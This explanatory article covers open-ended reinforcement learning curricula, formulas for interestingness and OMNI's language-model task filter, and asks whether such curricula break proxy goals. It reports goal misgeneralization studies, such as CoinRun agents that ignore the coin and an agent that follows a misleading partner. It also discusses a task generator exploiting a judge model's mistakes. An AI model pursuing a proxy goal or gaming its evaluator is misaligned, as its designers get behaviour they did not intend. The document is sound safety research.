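# Language-model judgements of interestingness in open-ended task generation, and whether they break proxy goals

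## Open-ended training and the problem of proxy goals

Open-ended learning is training meant to keep producing new tasks and skills without a fixed end point. In some recent systems, a language model is given a description of what a learning agent can already do and judges which new task would be interesting, and the agent trains on what the model picks. The people who build these systems mostly want agents with a broad range of abilities. A separate line of research, in AI safety, studies which goals capable agents end up pursuing. An agent can earn full reward throughout training while following a goal its designers never had in mind, without anyone noticing until circumstances change. The choice of training tasks matters to both lines of research because the mix of situations an agent trains on affects what it can do and which goal it learns.

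### Agents, levels and curricula

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then changes and sometimes returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward. A task is something the agent has to do, together with a reward that marks whether it has done it. A level is one specific layout or setting in which the agent attempts the task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates levels with Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI. Each game is a collection of levels, and a numerical seed determines the layout of each one. Researchers usually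 train a policy on 200 levels and then measure its reward over the full range of seeds, so memorizing the button presses for the training levels doesn't help on the other levels.

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks or levels an agent trains on, and in what order. The simplest curriculum, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard technique for complex environments.

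Choosing training tasks at random works badly when the supply of tasks is unlimited. Most tasks from a very large space are too hard for the agent, so it earns no reward and learns nothing, and it has already mastered many of the rest. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in DeepMind's XLand, a 3D world that can generate a vast number of multiplayer games. Reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of XLand tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. The team succeeded with a process that kept generating new tasks in response to the agent's performance, and the resulting agent earned some reward in every evaluation level that a human could solve.

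A curriculum that selects tasks of the right difficulty can still select pointless ones. It can track learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed, and favour tasks where the change is large. But Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) observe in *OMNI* that an agent under this rule could keep rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations forever, since each one is learnable. OMNI therefore adds a language model that screens tasks for interest, which they describe as roughly "worthwhile" and "novel".

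### The coin at the end of the level

A good curriculum in this sense produces a skilled agent but doesn't guarantee what the agent will use the skill for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese take the same moves in nearly every maze, so training hardly penalizes a mouse that has learned only to go to the corner. A proxy goal, such as going to the corner, earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations where it differs from the intended one. This can happen even when the reward is entirely correct, if the training situations leave more than one goal consistent with it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and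 colleagues, 2022) therefore separates the problem from specification gaming, in which the designers have rewarded the wrong thing.

The best-known demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), used CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training for 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels, the agents reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random accessible places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still got past the obstacles competently and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

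The agents' behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy in the same training run. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them.

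An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident while running through a level, so a raw count of coins overstates how well the agent has learned the goal. Langosco and colleagues corrected for this by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline predicts, even when the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so they may have been weakly attracted to it. In a replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and saw almost no change in the reward. In a second replication, in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a crude policy that only moves or jumps right. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper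 promotes a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, but neither figure involves that method. The three teams used different baselines, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but they agree on the main finding.

Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions, and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

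This is a surprisingly small fix, and it makes the original failure harder to blame on a lack of variety. The agents had played 100,000 levels with different terrain and hazards, which taught them to handle unfamiliar levels. But the coin was at the end of every level, so none of this variety discouraged them from simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues also conclude that more of this diversity would not have prevented the failure, and that the training lacked diversity "of a different sort".

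Sometimes much more variation is needed. In a maze game, the same team placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. Agents improved as it grew, but they kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The missing variation can also concern something other than an object's location. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples in a grid where monsters chase it and shields destroy the monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. Episode length is not an obvious thing to vary, and Shah and colleagues name the difficulty of anticipating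 all the relevant kinds of diversity as a core obstacle to using diverse training as a remedy.

### Failing at the task and pursuing the wrong one

An agent can also miss the coin because it dies in the lava. Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it reached the end of the level without the coin.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which another team had built to learn by imitation. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing it for a wrong one. In training, a second player often visited the spheres in the correct order, so following that player was a good strategy. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When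 they left the view alone but swapped the helpful player for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward. It did far worse than a random agent would have, even though it could observe its own past rewards. Safety researchers treat misdirected goals as a separate problem mainly because competence can make the result worse, as it did here.

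An agent's behaviour does not always show which kind of failure has occurred, so Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. It compares two explanations of the agent's path: that the agent was acting to maximize some reward, or that it was a "device", a table of fixed reactions to what was in front of it. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the intended reward is still low, the goal is at fault. The researchers tried the test on paths they constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.0674 for the path of a policy that had got lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people judge by behaviour.

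Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training must be diverse enough to give the agent robust capabilities, and there must be a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Open-ended training is meant to meet the first condition. If it does, whether goal misgeneralization can still arise depends on whether the same stream of tasks also happens to include cases where the proxies and the intended goals differ.

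### A new task, or the same task in new surroundings

A stream of training situations can vary in its starting states and in its reward rules. The difference is easy to see in XLand, where Stooke and colleagues build each situation from a world, a game and the other players. The world is the starting state: the terrain, the objects and where they lie, and the positions of the players. The game is the reward rule, a combination of relations such as being near an object, holding it or seeing it. For example, a game might reward a player for being near a purple sphere. If the player starts beside the sphere, it only has to stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and if the sphere is on a slope, the player may have to intercept it as it rolls. The reward rule is the same in all of these worlds. It changes if the player is instead rewarded for holding the sphere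 while keeping an opponent in view.

Changing the reward rule makes a new task, while changing only the world is variation within a task. Stooke and colleagues use "task" more broadly, to cover the world as well as the rule, so for them moving a sphere makes a new task. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing proxy goals. Moving the coin in CoinRun is variation within a task, since the coin is worth 10 points wherever it lies. It works against the proxy goal of running right, because an agent that only runs right no longer gets the reward. New terrain with the coin still at the end is also variation within a task, but it doesn't work against the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level that can separate the two goals a distinguishing level. A new task, such as reaching a particular monster, has its own reward, and it is much less clear how training on it would affect a proxy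 that the agent learned while collecting coins.

Recent evidence suggests that the old proxy may well survive. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The maze changed every episode, but the colour and shape always appeared together, so the reward didn't determine which of them mattered. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then gave all 108 agents a choice between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. The agents chose fairly consistently, although training hadn't required it. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting. Agents trained on two objects kept favouring features of the first even where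 those features played no part in the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

The experiment had only two stages in an eight-by-eight maze, and a curriculum of hundreds of tasks, or another design, might give different results. Studies also differ on which feature agents use as a proxy. Brown and Young found that shape guided their agents more strongly than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Still, the two-stage result is a reason to doubt that adding new tasks will remove a proxy goal as a side effect.

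In CoinRun, the researchers placed the coins themselves and already knew which proxy goal they were looking for. Nobody has that role in an open-ended system, where the curriculum determines what to train on next. In systems such as OMNI, a language model shapes the curriculum by judging which tasks are novel and worth learning. A coin moved a short way to the left is not very novel, and Zhang and colleagues give slight variations of tasks already learned as their standard example of uninteresting tasks. This raises the question of whether a language model's judgements of interestingness would pick out the variation that breaks a proxy goal.

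## What interestingness is and why formulas for it fail

Zhang and colleagues want an agent to train next on a task that is learnable, sufficiently novel and worth learning. A task is learnable if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time, which OMNI estimates from the agent's success rates. A task is "interesting" if it meets the other two conditions. Zhang and colleagues don't define these conditions further because they think people can judge them on sight, and they cite Justice Potter Stewart's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it".

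Other researchers have spent decades trying to replace that kind of judgement with a formula. Several of the formulas work well in the right setting, but each measures something that only resembles interestingness. An agent that follows such a formula can get stuck where what it measures differs from interestingness.

### One kitchen, six quantities

Suppose a kitchen robot can lay a fork beside a plate and has just begun to manage slicing a tomato. Slicing meets all three conditions for a good next task, because it is new to the robot, the robot is getting better at it, and a lot of cooking depends on it.

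Novelty is how much something differs from what came before. If the robot scatters the cutlery in a new pattern, the result is novel but pointless. Surprise is how far an outcome departs from the agent's prediction. A robot that guesses coin flips will be wrong half the time, however long it plays. Difficulty is how rarely the agent succeeds. Lifting the fridge is as difficult as a task can be, but the outcome isn't surprising, because the fridge never moves.

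Regret is the reward the best possible policy would get minus the reward the agent gets. It is zero for lifting the fridge, which no policy could do, and high for cooking a five-course meal, which a better policy could do. But the robot makes no learning progress on the meal, because its success rate stays at zero. It may well make progress on laying the fork a centimetre further to the left, if its aim is improving, but this adds almost nothing to what it can do.

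Whether a task is interesting also depends on the learner, since slicing tomatoes is no longer interesting for a robot that has mastered it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore treats interestingness as a relation between a thing and the learner's current state.

### Novelty search and POET

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of networks, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the goal, but in a maze with dead ends near the goal, that score leads the search into the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley instead scored each robot by how much its final position differed from the final positions of others:

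novelty of x = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new robot's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel at the time. The formula doesn't include the goal, yet novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40 for the score based on distance to the goal and 4 of 40 for random selection. The robots had to learn to get around walls to keep ending up in new places.

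Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could count as novel by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about mazes. Search using the goal-based score succeeded in only 2 of 100 runs, so the result is no reason to go back to that score.

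In the enclosed maze, novelty search still succeeded about as quickly when the researchers described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of only its final position, so the number of possible behaviours was apparently not the problem. In another trial, they described robots only by their distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places counted as alike, and the success rate dropped to 11 of 40. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which differences count, which is a large part of what a measure of interestingness was supposed to work out.

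Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied novelty to the training environments themselves. The algorithm generates obstacle courses while it trains a simulated two-legged walker for each one. According to Uber, where the researchers developed POET, a course becomes eligible for copying once its walker scores well enough. POET makes small random changes to each copy and starts it with the parent course's walker. It discards new courses that are too hard or too easy and keeps the few most novel of the rest. POET's walkers learned to cross many courses that other walkers, trained directly on those courses, could not.

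POET's two filters correspond roughly to "learnable" and "novel", but it has no filter for "worth learning". A course with a slightly wider gap than the last one can pass both. Ranking the candidates doesn't prevent this, because some course always ranks first, even if they are all minor variants. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up paper, notes that it was hard to establish how far the method could go because the original experiments covered a limited domain and there was no general measure of progress.

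A ranking by novelty also depends on how the designer measures distance. POET encodes each course as a list of numbers, and *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) gives two reasons why comparing these lists is misleading. The generator uses the numbers with some randomness, so two courses with nearly identical lists can look very different, and each number needs its own scaling.

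Li and colleagues instead compare levels by what the agent does in them. They run the current policy in both levels and sample the states it visits and the actions it takes. The distance between the levels is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of samples, which is the smallest average shift that would turn one set into the other. A new level's score is its distance from the most similar level already stored. They wanted such a measure because a curriculum based on regret can fill up with near-duplicates. If two similar levels both have high regret, training on one makes the other redundant. In their tests, choosing levels by distance alone worked better than choosing by regret alone, and combining the two worked best.

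This measure would avoid many trivial variants, but it could also miss important ones. If researchers move the coin in CoinRun, an agent that only runs right takes much the same path and presses much the same buttons. The two levels would score as similar, except insofar as the state description reflects the coin's position, even though training on the level with the moved coin could correct the agent. This is an inference from how the measure works, since Li and colleagues did not study proxy goals.

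### Curiosity and compression progress

Other formulas depend on what the agent can predict. In the simplest version of artificial curiosity, the agent trains a model to predict its next observation and receives the prediction error as a reward. The agent therefore goes where its predictions are bad and moves on as the model improves there.

Unpredictable noise breaks this scheme because the errors never shrink. The standard example is a television that shows random images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

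Researchers have tried limiting the agent's curiosity to things it can affect, which excludes a television that flickers by itself. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, an agent with a remote control gets stuck again, since it now causes the noise. Rewarding novelty instead of prediction error doesn't solve the problem either. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) contrasts a television that flips at random among a few preset images, which keeps surprising an agent but soon stops being novel, with one that shows an endless series of new images and so stays novel.

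An older solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent when its errors shrink. The agent then gets no reward for noise, because its predictions of noise never improve. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares rewarding improvement with rewarding raw error in a grid of 900 cells, each showing the agent 200 black or white pixels. In half the cells, the pixels change at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well the agent's model predicted the other half, where there was something to learn. With raw error as the reward, the average error was 7.11, almost the same as 7.07, the lowest average error possible on pure noise. With improvement as the reward, it was 2.94. The experiment had only five runs per method in a world designed to contain the trap, but the difference between the methods is far larger than the variation between runs.

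Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) turned the idea into a general theory of interest. A learner that finds a pattern in its past observations can store them in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets a physicist describe many falling apples with one short rule. Schmidhuber equates interestingness with the rate at which the description gets shorter. If a record takes 1,000 bits today and 700 tomorrow, the learner gets a reward of 300. If it still takes 700 the day after, the reward is zero. On this account, a dark room is boring because the learner can already compress it almost completely, and white noise is boring because the learner will never be able to compress it.

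In principle, the theory also deals with near-copies. A robot that had fully learned how to put an object in a given place could describe each new arrangement of silverware very briefly, and would gain nothing from another one. But the theory leaves out usefulness. Schmidhuber deliberately separates interest from external rewards, assuming that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. The learner could therefore spend a long time on a subject that is compressible but useless.

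As Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, one can measure compression progress only after the learning is done, whereas a curriculum has to choose a task before the agent trains on it. They suggest predicting future progress from past progress. Using a mathematical model of compression, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in three simple kinds of computer program. A curriculum could use this to decide when to give up on a task, but it helps less with a task the agent has never attempted, because there is no past progress to extrapolate from.

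### How OMNI measures learning progress

OMNI uses a simpler relative of these ideas that requires only success rates. At regular intervals, it tests the agent on every task in the pool and records how often the agent succeeds. It then corrects for luck, using the success rate of a policy that acts at random:

normalized success = (agent's success − random success) / (1 − random success)

If random actions complete a task 20% of the time and the agent completes it 60% of the time, the agent's corrected success rate is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. An agent that does no better than chance gets 0. Zhang and colleagues added this correction to an earlier method, which neglected tasks that an untrained agent often completed by accident. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, agents learned more tasks with the correction than without it.

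Next, OMNI keeps two moving averages for each task. After every test, the fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the new normalized success rate, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. The averages agree when the agent's performance is stable, but the slow one lags behind when performance changes, so the gap between them indicates how much performance has changed recently.

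OMNI doesn't use the gap directly. It first passes both averages through a function that stretches differences at low success rates and shrinks them at high ones:

f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p))

All the experiments use θ = 0.1, which gives f(p) = 0.9p/(0.8p + 0.1). Learning progress is the absolute difference between f(fast average) and f(slow average).

Suppose the slow average is 0.1 and the fast one is 0.2. Then f(0.1) = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 and f(0.2) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69, so the task scores about 0.19. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.9, f gives about 0.973 and 0.988, and the score is about 0.015. The same rise of ten percentage points therefore scores roughly thirteen times as much when the agent is only starting to learn the task. The score uses the absolute difference, so a falling success rate also raises it, and a task the agent is forgetting comes back into training.

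The score also falls after the agent masters a task. If normalized success jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score is about 0.42 after the first test and 0.47 after the second, then drops to about 0.15 after ten tests and below 0.05 after twenty. OMNI rescales the scores across all tasks and converts them into probabilities, so the agent trains mostly on the tasks with the highest scores.

This procedure filters out tasks that the agent has mastered and tasks where it always fails, but it doesn't account for what a task consists of. Crafter includes a task to collect one piece of wood, and Zhang and colleagues added versions that require two to ten pieces. As the agent gets better at gathering wood, its success rate rises on all ten tasks, and each rise counts as learning progress even though the agent is learning a single skill. If all ten score equally, the nine added versions take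 up nine tenths of the training time spent on these tasks. Once the success rates level off, versions that require eleven or twelve pieces could replace them, and an unlimited task space always contains more such versions.

To subtract points for similarity, a designer would have to specify how similar collecting one piece of wood is to collecting two, how similar it is to collecting a diamond, and so on for every other pair of tasks.

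### The argument for asking a language model

Zhang and colleagues propose having a language model make these comparisons. They reason that people can recognize what is interesting without being able to define it, and that they write about what interests and bores them. A model trained on an enormous amount of this writing should have learned to recognize it too.

People seem to have some ability of this kind. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues which found that people naturally track their own learning progress as they explore. But they don't always do it well. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review of research on learning, describes accurate judgement of one's own knowledge as the starting point for choosing what to learn. It reports on many school programmes that try to improve this judgement, which pupils wouldn't need if their judgement were already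 reliable. This research is also about people judging what they themselves should learn, while OMNI needs a judgement about what another learner should do next, which is closer to a teacher's job.

The claim about writing is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues don't test it separately. People write about a biased sample of what they do. Someone learning to drive may tell friends about a first trip on the motorway, but probably not about reversing into the same garage for the thirtieth time from a slightly different angle, though that attempt may also have been useful. If dull but necessary practice is rare in text, a model could learn to undervalue it, along with other dull changes such as a moved coin, though this is speculation.

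Zhang and colleagues found that agents learned more tasks when a language model screened the curriculum, which is some evidence that models have absorbed the human sense of what is interesting. However, the researchers also told the model what to look for. Their prompt for Crafter included worked examples that labelled repeats of a mastered task, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood, "False" for interesting. For a second game, the prompt described interesting tasks as novel, diverse and worth learning, and its examples ruled out recombinations of familiar instructions. A third prompt, for a simulated kitchen, gave much the same description without worked examples. The experiments therefore show that a model can apply a rough human description to many tasks. That is a valuable result, but it leaves open how much of the judgement came from the model's training text and whether people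 would agree with it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach has worked in practice but doubt that it will generalize. They argue that a machine differs from a person in how it learns and what it already knows, so tasks that would teach a person something may not teach the machine anything. They also argue that a language model has no special insight even into what it could learn next itself. This objection is stronger against OMNI's judgement of what is worth learning, for which OMNI has no measurement, than against its judgement of what is learnable, because in the main experiments OMNI measures the agent's progress directly. Schmidhuber is defending a rival theory, but the objection doesn't depend on that theory being right.

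### Goodhart's law

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of earlier formulas with Goodhart's law, which they quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the robots' final position was a good indicator of skill while walls surrounded the maze, but not once they could reach new positions just by wandering out. Lehman et al. collect many such cases from evolutionary computing in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and compare evolution to a genie that satisfies the letter of a request in a way nobody anticipated.

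Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the law also applies to their own method. They expect any model of interestingness to reveal flaws once something optimizes against it. They give the example of fine-tuning a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. The generator might learn to produce whatever the model overrates, and the model's approval would then be weak evidence that the tasks are interesting.

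The danger depends on how hard the system optimizes. OMNI's language model mostly sorts a fixed list of tasks into interesting and boring ones. The list wasn't written to score well with the model, so the model's mistakes should be ordinary errors of judgement. In the kitchen experiment, a language model proposes the tasks itself, which gives its preferences more influence, but it still isn't trained to score well with a judge. A generator trained against a judge for thousands of rounds would find far more of the judge's mistakes. A language model may well withstand more optimization than a simple formula, since it can take more into account, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is immune.

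As a remedy, they suggest continuing to ask people whether the chosen tasks are interesting and updating the model with the answers. That could correct the model where it departs from human opinion, but it would not help where people themselves find a useful task boring.

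## OMNI: a language model filters and proposes tasks

OMNI measures which tasks the agent can learn and uses a language model to judge which are worth learning. In two of its experiments, the model filters a list of tasks that the researchers wrote beforehand, and in a third, the model writes the tasks. In all three, Zhang and colleagues found that agents learned more tasks than under a curriculum based on learning progress alone. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model's judgement of what is interesting, because the researchers played a large part in deciding which tasks were boring and told the model so.

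### How the filter works

OMNI first gives every task a weight based on learning progress, which is high where the agent's success rate has recently changed. The language model then sorts the pool of tasks in a loop:

1. OMNI takes the unsorted task at which the agent succeeds most often and marks it as interesting.
2. The model decides which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do that one, and OMNI marks those as boring.
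3. OMNI goes back to the first step and continues until it has sorted every task.

OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone. It then picks the agent's next task at random, in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the pool contains five tasks from Crafter. The success rates and weights below are invented for illustration.

| Task | Success rate | Weight before filtering | Judgement | Weight after filtering | Share of training |
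|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.90 | 0.05 | interesting | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Collect 2 wood | 0.60 | 0.30 | boring | 0.0003 | 0.07% |
| Collect 3 wood | 0.30 | 0.30 | boring | 0.0003 | 0.07% |
| Place a table | 0.20 | 0.25 | interesting | 0.25 | 62.4% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 0.05 | 0.10 | interesting | 0.10 | 25.0% |

"Collect wood" has the highest success rate, so OMNI marks it as interesting without querying the model. The model then assesses the other four tasks and classifies "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as too similar to be interesting. The agent is better at placing a table than at the remaining pickaxe task, so OMNI marks the table as interesting next. The model doesn't label the pickaxe boring when compared with the table, so the pickaxe is marked as interesting too. Filtering cuts the share of training spent on collecting two or three pieces of wood from 60%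 to about 0.15%, and most of the training time goes to the table.

The order in which the loop considers tasks determines which of several similar tasks it keeps. An agent usually finds it easier to collect one piece of wood than two, so the one-piece task comes up first and the tasks with larger amounts count as copies of it. Once the agent masters collecting one piece, that task's learning-progress weight also falls, and the whole group nearly disappears from training. The group can return if the agent starts to forget how to collect wood.

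The model judges each task as either interesting or boring. A task it finds slightly repetitive gets the same penalty as an exact duplicate, and would need a thousand times the learning progress of an interesting task to get equal training time. Boring tasks still have a small chance of being selected. The penalty matters less when the agent has stopped progressing on everything else, because OMNI picks tasks by their relative weights.

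The model's only information about the agent comes from the prompt. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues list the prompt's main parts as an instruction about the goal, a description of the environment and its tasks, the tasks the agent already does well, and the tasks to judge. In the instruction, the agent's goal is to "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible". This goal calls for variety among skills, which is a good reason for a model following the instruction to reject a second way of practising the same skill.

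OMNI used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 as judges. For Crafter, Zhang and colleagues' published code includes a folder of data processed from saved GPT-3 predictions. Saving the answers is practical because a fixed list of tasks limits the number of possible questions. The saved answers are in effect a table of which tasks make which others boring, and the agent's changing success rates determine the order in which OMNI consults it.

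### Learning more tasks in Crafter

The Crafter experiment began with 15 tasks that the researchers counted as interesting. Six involve collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond or a drink. Six involve making a pickaxe or a sword from wood, stone or iron, and three involve placing a stone, a table or a furnace. Many tasks depend on earlier ones. For instance, the agent needs wood to build a table and has to stand near a table to make a pickaxe.

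The researchers then added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones in larger amounts. The six collecting tasks are repeated with amounts from two to ten and the other nine with amounts from two to five, which gives 6 × 9 + 9 × 4 = 90 tasks. The researchers also added more than 1,000 tasks that the agent could never complete, to represent the many out-of-reach tasks in an open-ended environment.

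Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) reproduced this setup using Zhang and colleagues' code and describe the training in *Syllabus*. An episode lasts 1,500 steps. The agent works on one task at a time, with up to 300 steps for each, and receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds or −1 if it runs out of time. It then gets another task in the same episode. The agent sees the game as a 64-by-64-pixel image and receives the current task as a separate code.

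Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance of being chosen, and with the learning-progress curriculum without the language model. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned in Crafter and the two other environments.

| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 105 learnable tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
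| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen, tasks written by GPT-4 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The composition of the Crafter task pool explains much of the pattern. Under uniform sampling, about 91% of the agent's tasks are impossible, and only 1.3% are among the 15 interesting ones. Learning progress is enough to remove the impossible tasks, but 90 of the 105 that remain are repeats. An agent that follows only learning progress can therefore still spend most of its time on repeats, which the language model filters out.

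The sizes of the gains therefore depend on how the researchers built the task pool. Uniform sampling would have done better with fewer impossible tasks, and the language model would have had less to remove with one repeat per skill instead of six. Zhang and colleagues included so many of both because they expect unlimited task spaces to consist mostly of impossible tasks and trivial variants. The experiment shows that a language model can handle such a pool, but not how often real task spaces resemble it.

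OMNI's agents learned more of the boring repeats than agents trained with learning progress alone, even though the filter discouraged those tasks. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals gives about 68 of the 90 repeats for OMNI and about 46 for learning progress alone. This is probably because the repeats depend on basic skills. An agent must learn to mine iron before it can collect five pieces, and once it can mine one, it has done most of the learning it needs for five. OMNI's agents learn to mine iron sooner and then need little extra practice for the repeats.

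This result supports calling the repeats boring in Crafter, but it depends on how closely the repeats resemble the original tasks. Collecting five pieces of iron takes the same actions as collecting one, repeated. If a task had a similar name but required something new, the agent might not learn it as easily, and the filter would hold it back just as much.

### BabyAI and a kitchen without a task list

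BabyAI is a simple grid world in which an agent follows written instructions to do things such as go to a ball or put one object next to another. Instructions can be combined, so a small vocabulary produces many tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 1,364 of them, and OMNI raised the number that the agents learned from four to eight.

The improvement is in the same direction as in Crafter, but eight tasks are only about 0.6% of the pool. Even a good curriculum can't help much if the agent struggles with nearly every task. The counts are also so small that one or two tasks would change the comparison a lot. BabyAI is useful evidence mainly because its boring tasks differ from Crafter's. The prompt's examples treat recombinations of familiar instructions as boring, so the model had to do more than spot a changed number.

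Both games require someone to write a list of tasks in advance. In the third experiment, GPT-4 instead proposes new tasks based on what the agent can already do. The experiment takes place in a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms from the Allen Institute for AI.

To train on an invented task, the agent needs a reward for completing it. In a game with a fixed list of tasks, programmers can write the success checks in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue that an unlimited supply of tasks requires a universal reward function, meaning a way to tell whether the agent has completed any given task. They had GPT-4 write the check for each task as a short program. If the task was to put an apple in the fridge, for example, the program could look up the apple's position in the simulator and return success if it was inside.

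OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks in the kitchen, compared with two using learning progress and none using uniform sampling. This is the largest relative gain of the three experiments, and it has the most possible explanations. A model that only filters a list can improve results only through which tasks it removes, but a model that writes the tasks could also help by proposing ones that are feasible in a kitchen, about the right difficulty, and simple to check for success. It could do this without much sense of what is interesting.

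But the kitchen prompt had no worked examples, so more of the judgement came from GPT-4 itself. Zhang and colleagues claim that language models have learned human ideas of interestingness from their training text. The kitchen is therefore a better test of this claim than Crafter, although its result is harder to interpret.

### The comparison with an oracle

To measure how much GPT-3's mistakes hurt the agents, Zhang and colleagues also replaced it with an "oracle", a hand-built judge that always gives the answer the researchers consider correct. In Crafter, the oracle treats the 15 original tasks as interesting and the repeats as boring. Agents trained with GPT-3 did nearly as well as those trained with the oracle.

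The near-tie between GPT-3 and the oracle shows that GPT-3 reproduced the researchers' classification of tasks well enough for its remaining errors not to matter much in training. It doesn't show that GPT-3 judges interestingness almost perfectly, because the oracle's answers are the researchers' own labels for tasks they had designed to be interesting or boring. No outside group rated the tasks, and the researchers didn't base the labels on measurements of which tasks help an agent most.

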